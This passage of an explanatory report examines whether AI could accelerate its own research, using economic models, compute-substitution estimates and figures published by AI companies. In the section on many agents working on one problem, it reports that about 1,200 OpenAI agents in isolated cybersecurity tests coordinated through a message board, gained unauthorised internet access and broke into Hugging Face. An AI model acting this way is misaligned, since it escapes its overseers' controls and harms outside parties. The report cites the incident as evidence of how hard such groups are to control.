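| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, so he warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more informative about which kind of progress is likely to hold AI research back. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of cases. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

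Within a single task, the model still treats many mediocre attempts as equal to one excellent attempt. An AI system that chose research directions better than any person would therefore count only as more efficient. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

### Whether better AI adds enough research effort

Cunningham and colleagues test a feedback loop against the experience of AI companies. In their model, more efficient software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research makes software more efficient still. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of more than 1 percent, progress accelerates without more people or computers.

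They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They estimate the return to research at about 1, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points is enough to double research effort, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

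The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. Studies from around that time had not shown that AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed them down. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about half.

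Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point. Engineers' productivity is also only part of research effort, which includes computing power.

The 15 percent threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast software efficiency has been growing. The table applies their method to three published growth rates.

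| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, a gain of 9 percent per point would already be enough to make the loop self-sustaining. The 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 9 of the 16 points, each of those points would have added more than 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues think the gains from newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

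Even a self-sustaining loop might last only briefly. AI may be best at problems with quick and clear tests, such as making code run faster. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half of the computing power. If AI cut the first step's computing needs to almost nothing, training would become nearly twice as efficient, and further improvement would have to come from the second step. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They also think AI progress could speed up in software and mathematics well before it does in work whose results are harder to check.

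### Whether researchers can replace experiments

AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine whether more research labour could make up for a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. They use σ for the elasticity of substitution between research labour and this computing power, and γ for the share of research spending that goes to computing power. They assume AI can fully replace human researchers.

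| Labour and computing power for experiments | Condition for accelerating progress |
|---|---|
| Easy to substitute (σ above 1) | λ > β |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Hard to substitute (σ below 1) | β < 0 |

The first condition is the same as for the simple software loop. The second requires β to be below 0.5 instead of below 1 if λ is 1 and half of research spending goes to computing power. The third is so strict that, if it held, a constant number of human researchers could also produce accelerating growth, and Whitfill and Wu consider it implausible. An explosion in software alone is therefore unlikely if σ is below 1.

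The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used much more of it per employee. A strong response to such a price change implies that computing power and researchers are easy to substitute for each other. This method gave a σ of 2.6.

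Whitfill and Wu then changed how they measured experiments, because a small test may reveal little about how an idea will work in the largest models. The new measure counts experiments nearly as large as the leading models, so if training a leading model takes ten times as much computing power as before, each experiment does too. Because leading models keep growing, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers by this measure. The estimate of σ fell to about zero, the value at which extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

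The data are too weak to show which estimate is right. Companies did not publish how much computing power they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of the amount used for training. The estimates would be affected if that share changed over time, though not if it was constant at some other level. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because the assumption implies that the number of large experiments never changed. The staff numbers also included people outside research, and some wages came from job advertisements.

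The answer may also change as AI improves. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that more research might improve these predictions. AI researchers could then learn more with the same computers by designing better small experiments.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers have plenty of uses for extra computing power. In August 2026, the company restricted where staff could run its new Astra model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that computing power for experiments with that class of model fell by 59 percent in the following week, and that experiments with other models used about 85 percent of the computing power this freed. The episode does not measure σ, but OpenAI probably had not already run most of the experiments worth running.

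### What the companies report

Several AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues report two such figures for Anthropic. OpenAI followed its September report with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) in November.

| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI's share of approved code | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
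| Anthropic | Research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Days of agent work per day of human work | Below 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents complete unaided | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily use of AI, at list prices | Over $600, mid-August 2026 | $2,400, October 2026 |

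These figures show that AI labour has grown rapidly, but not how much this has sped up research. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much science. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had much more computing power than a year earlier.

Agents also did some kinds of work much better than others. In OpenAI's November figures, they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Over the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a minimal part of agents' output, and people still chose which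 ideas to pursue.

Google DeepMind looked directly for a speed-up in its own AI progress. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on its newest model at the time, found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

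Six weeks later, however, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The company had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

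His remarks do not necessarily contradict the October finding. AI can do a large share of the work of developing each new model even if models improve at the same rate as before. Four releases in five weeks could also reflect a decision to sell several versions of one system. The October finding is better evidence about the pace of progress because it is based on a measured trend, though it cannot show whether the pace changed afterwards.

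### How AI can write most of the code while progress keeps its pace

Writing code is only one part of AI research. Someone also has to choose the problem, design the experiment, wait for the results and decide what they mean. Anthropic's figures for 2026 show that AI wrote more than four-fifths of the company's approved code but completed only about a quarter of the research and development work without close supervision.

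If AI could do 26 percent of research tasks and no others, even unlimited AI labour would have a limited effect. Under Tadepalli's second ceiling, research effort could rise by at most 116 percent at σ = 0.61, 54 percent at σ = 0.3 and 35 percent at σ = 0. Progress would speed up by less if researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 0.5, for example, a 54 percent rise in research effort would make progress 24 percent faster.

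The amount of code is also a poor measure of what it achieves. The number of lines that Anthropic's engineers added to its software each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but even the engineers' own estimate of their productivity gain was only half as large. When code takes less effort to write, people may write programs they would not have bothered with before, and these are likely to be less valuable.

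In semi-endogenous theory, research effort has to keep growing just to maintain a constant rate of progress. Tadepalli's figures imply that research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year during AI's recent progress. If a company could increase its staff only 1.5-fold next year, AI would have to raise each researcher's output by 60 percent to maintain the same pace. AI would then be essential to the company's progress without accelerating it, much as Jones argues that electricity and computers may have helped keep US growth at 2 percent.

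A steady pace in 2026 is therefore compatible with AI acting as extra research labour. It counts against the simplest version of the comparison, in which each day of agent work equals a day of human work and all other inputs increase along with labour.

### Many agents on one problem

Whether more agents are useful depends partly on how often they try the same thing. The table uses OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday to show how fast research would progress, compared with the same people working without agents, if it needed only labour.

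| Value of an agent-workday | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to a human workday | 4.1 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| One-fifth of a human workday | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |

An experiment could measure λ for AI agents by giving the same research problem to groups of different sizes. If ten agents made only three times as much progress as one in the same time, λ would be about 0.5. Chan and colleagues list duplication among the things that could slow AI research, but they rely on historical data about AI progress to judge how fast returns diminish. Those data mostly describe human researchers, who differ in training and taste, so copies of one model may be more likely than those researchers to have the same idea.

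Copies may also find it easier to share what they learn. In 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that large groups of agents can work together without anyone organising them, and that such groups are hard to control. It does not show how much more 1,200 agents achieved than 100 would have.

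There is some evidence of crowding when human scientists use AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. The threefold difference probably overstates the effect of AI, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. The narrowing is small, but it suggests that some of the extra work went into subjects that were already crowded.

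AI can also draw researchers into neglected subjects. Hill and Stein studied AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those with known structures. AlphaFold2 supplied missing information, which gave researchers new problems to work on.

Competition may also affect the choice of projects. In Bazzichi and colleagues' own model, companies innovate by combining ideas, and combinations of very different ideas are riskier but more valuable. AI makes such combinations easier, so companies at first attempt more of them. But AI helps their competitors too, so a new product has less time to earn money before a better one replaces it. Under some conditions, once AI does a large enough share of the research, companies turn to safer, smaller improvements. Innovations then arrive more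 often, but each adds less to knowledge.

### Proofs and papers

Mathematics is well suited to large amounts of AI labour because it needs no laboratory and checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. According to OpenAI's *Milestone* page, one of the company's models solved the 80-year-old unit distance problem in May 2026. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the solution disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

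Mathematicians can also write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. When checking takes this little effort, they can run many attempts and keep the one that works. Duplicated and failed attempts use computing power but take little of anyone's time. OpenAI's success does not provide an estimate of λ, however, because a published proof does not show how many agents worked on it or how much longer fewer agents would have taken.

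Most scientific papers do not come with a proof that a computer can check. AI can make papers quicker to write, but people still have to decide which ones are worth reading. If the number of papers doubles and the time scientists spend reading stays the same, each paper gets half as much attention on average, and good work becomes harder to find. Some of the extra papers may be useful, but the number of papers alone does not measure how much knowledge the additional labour produces.
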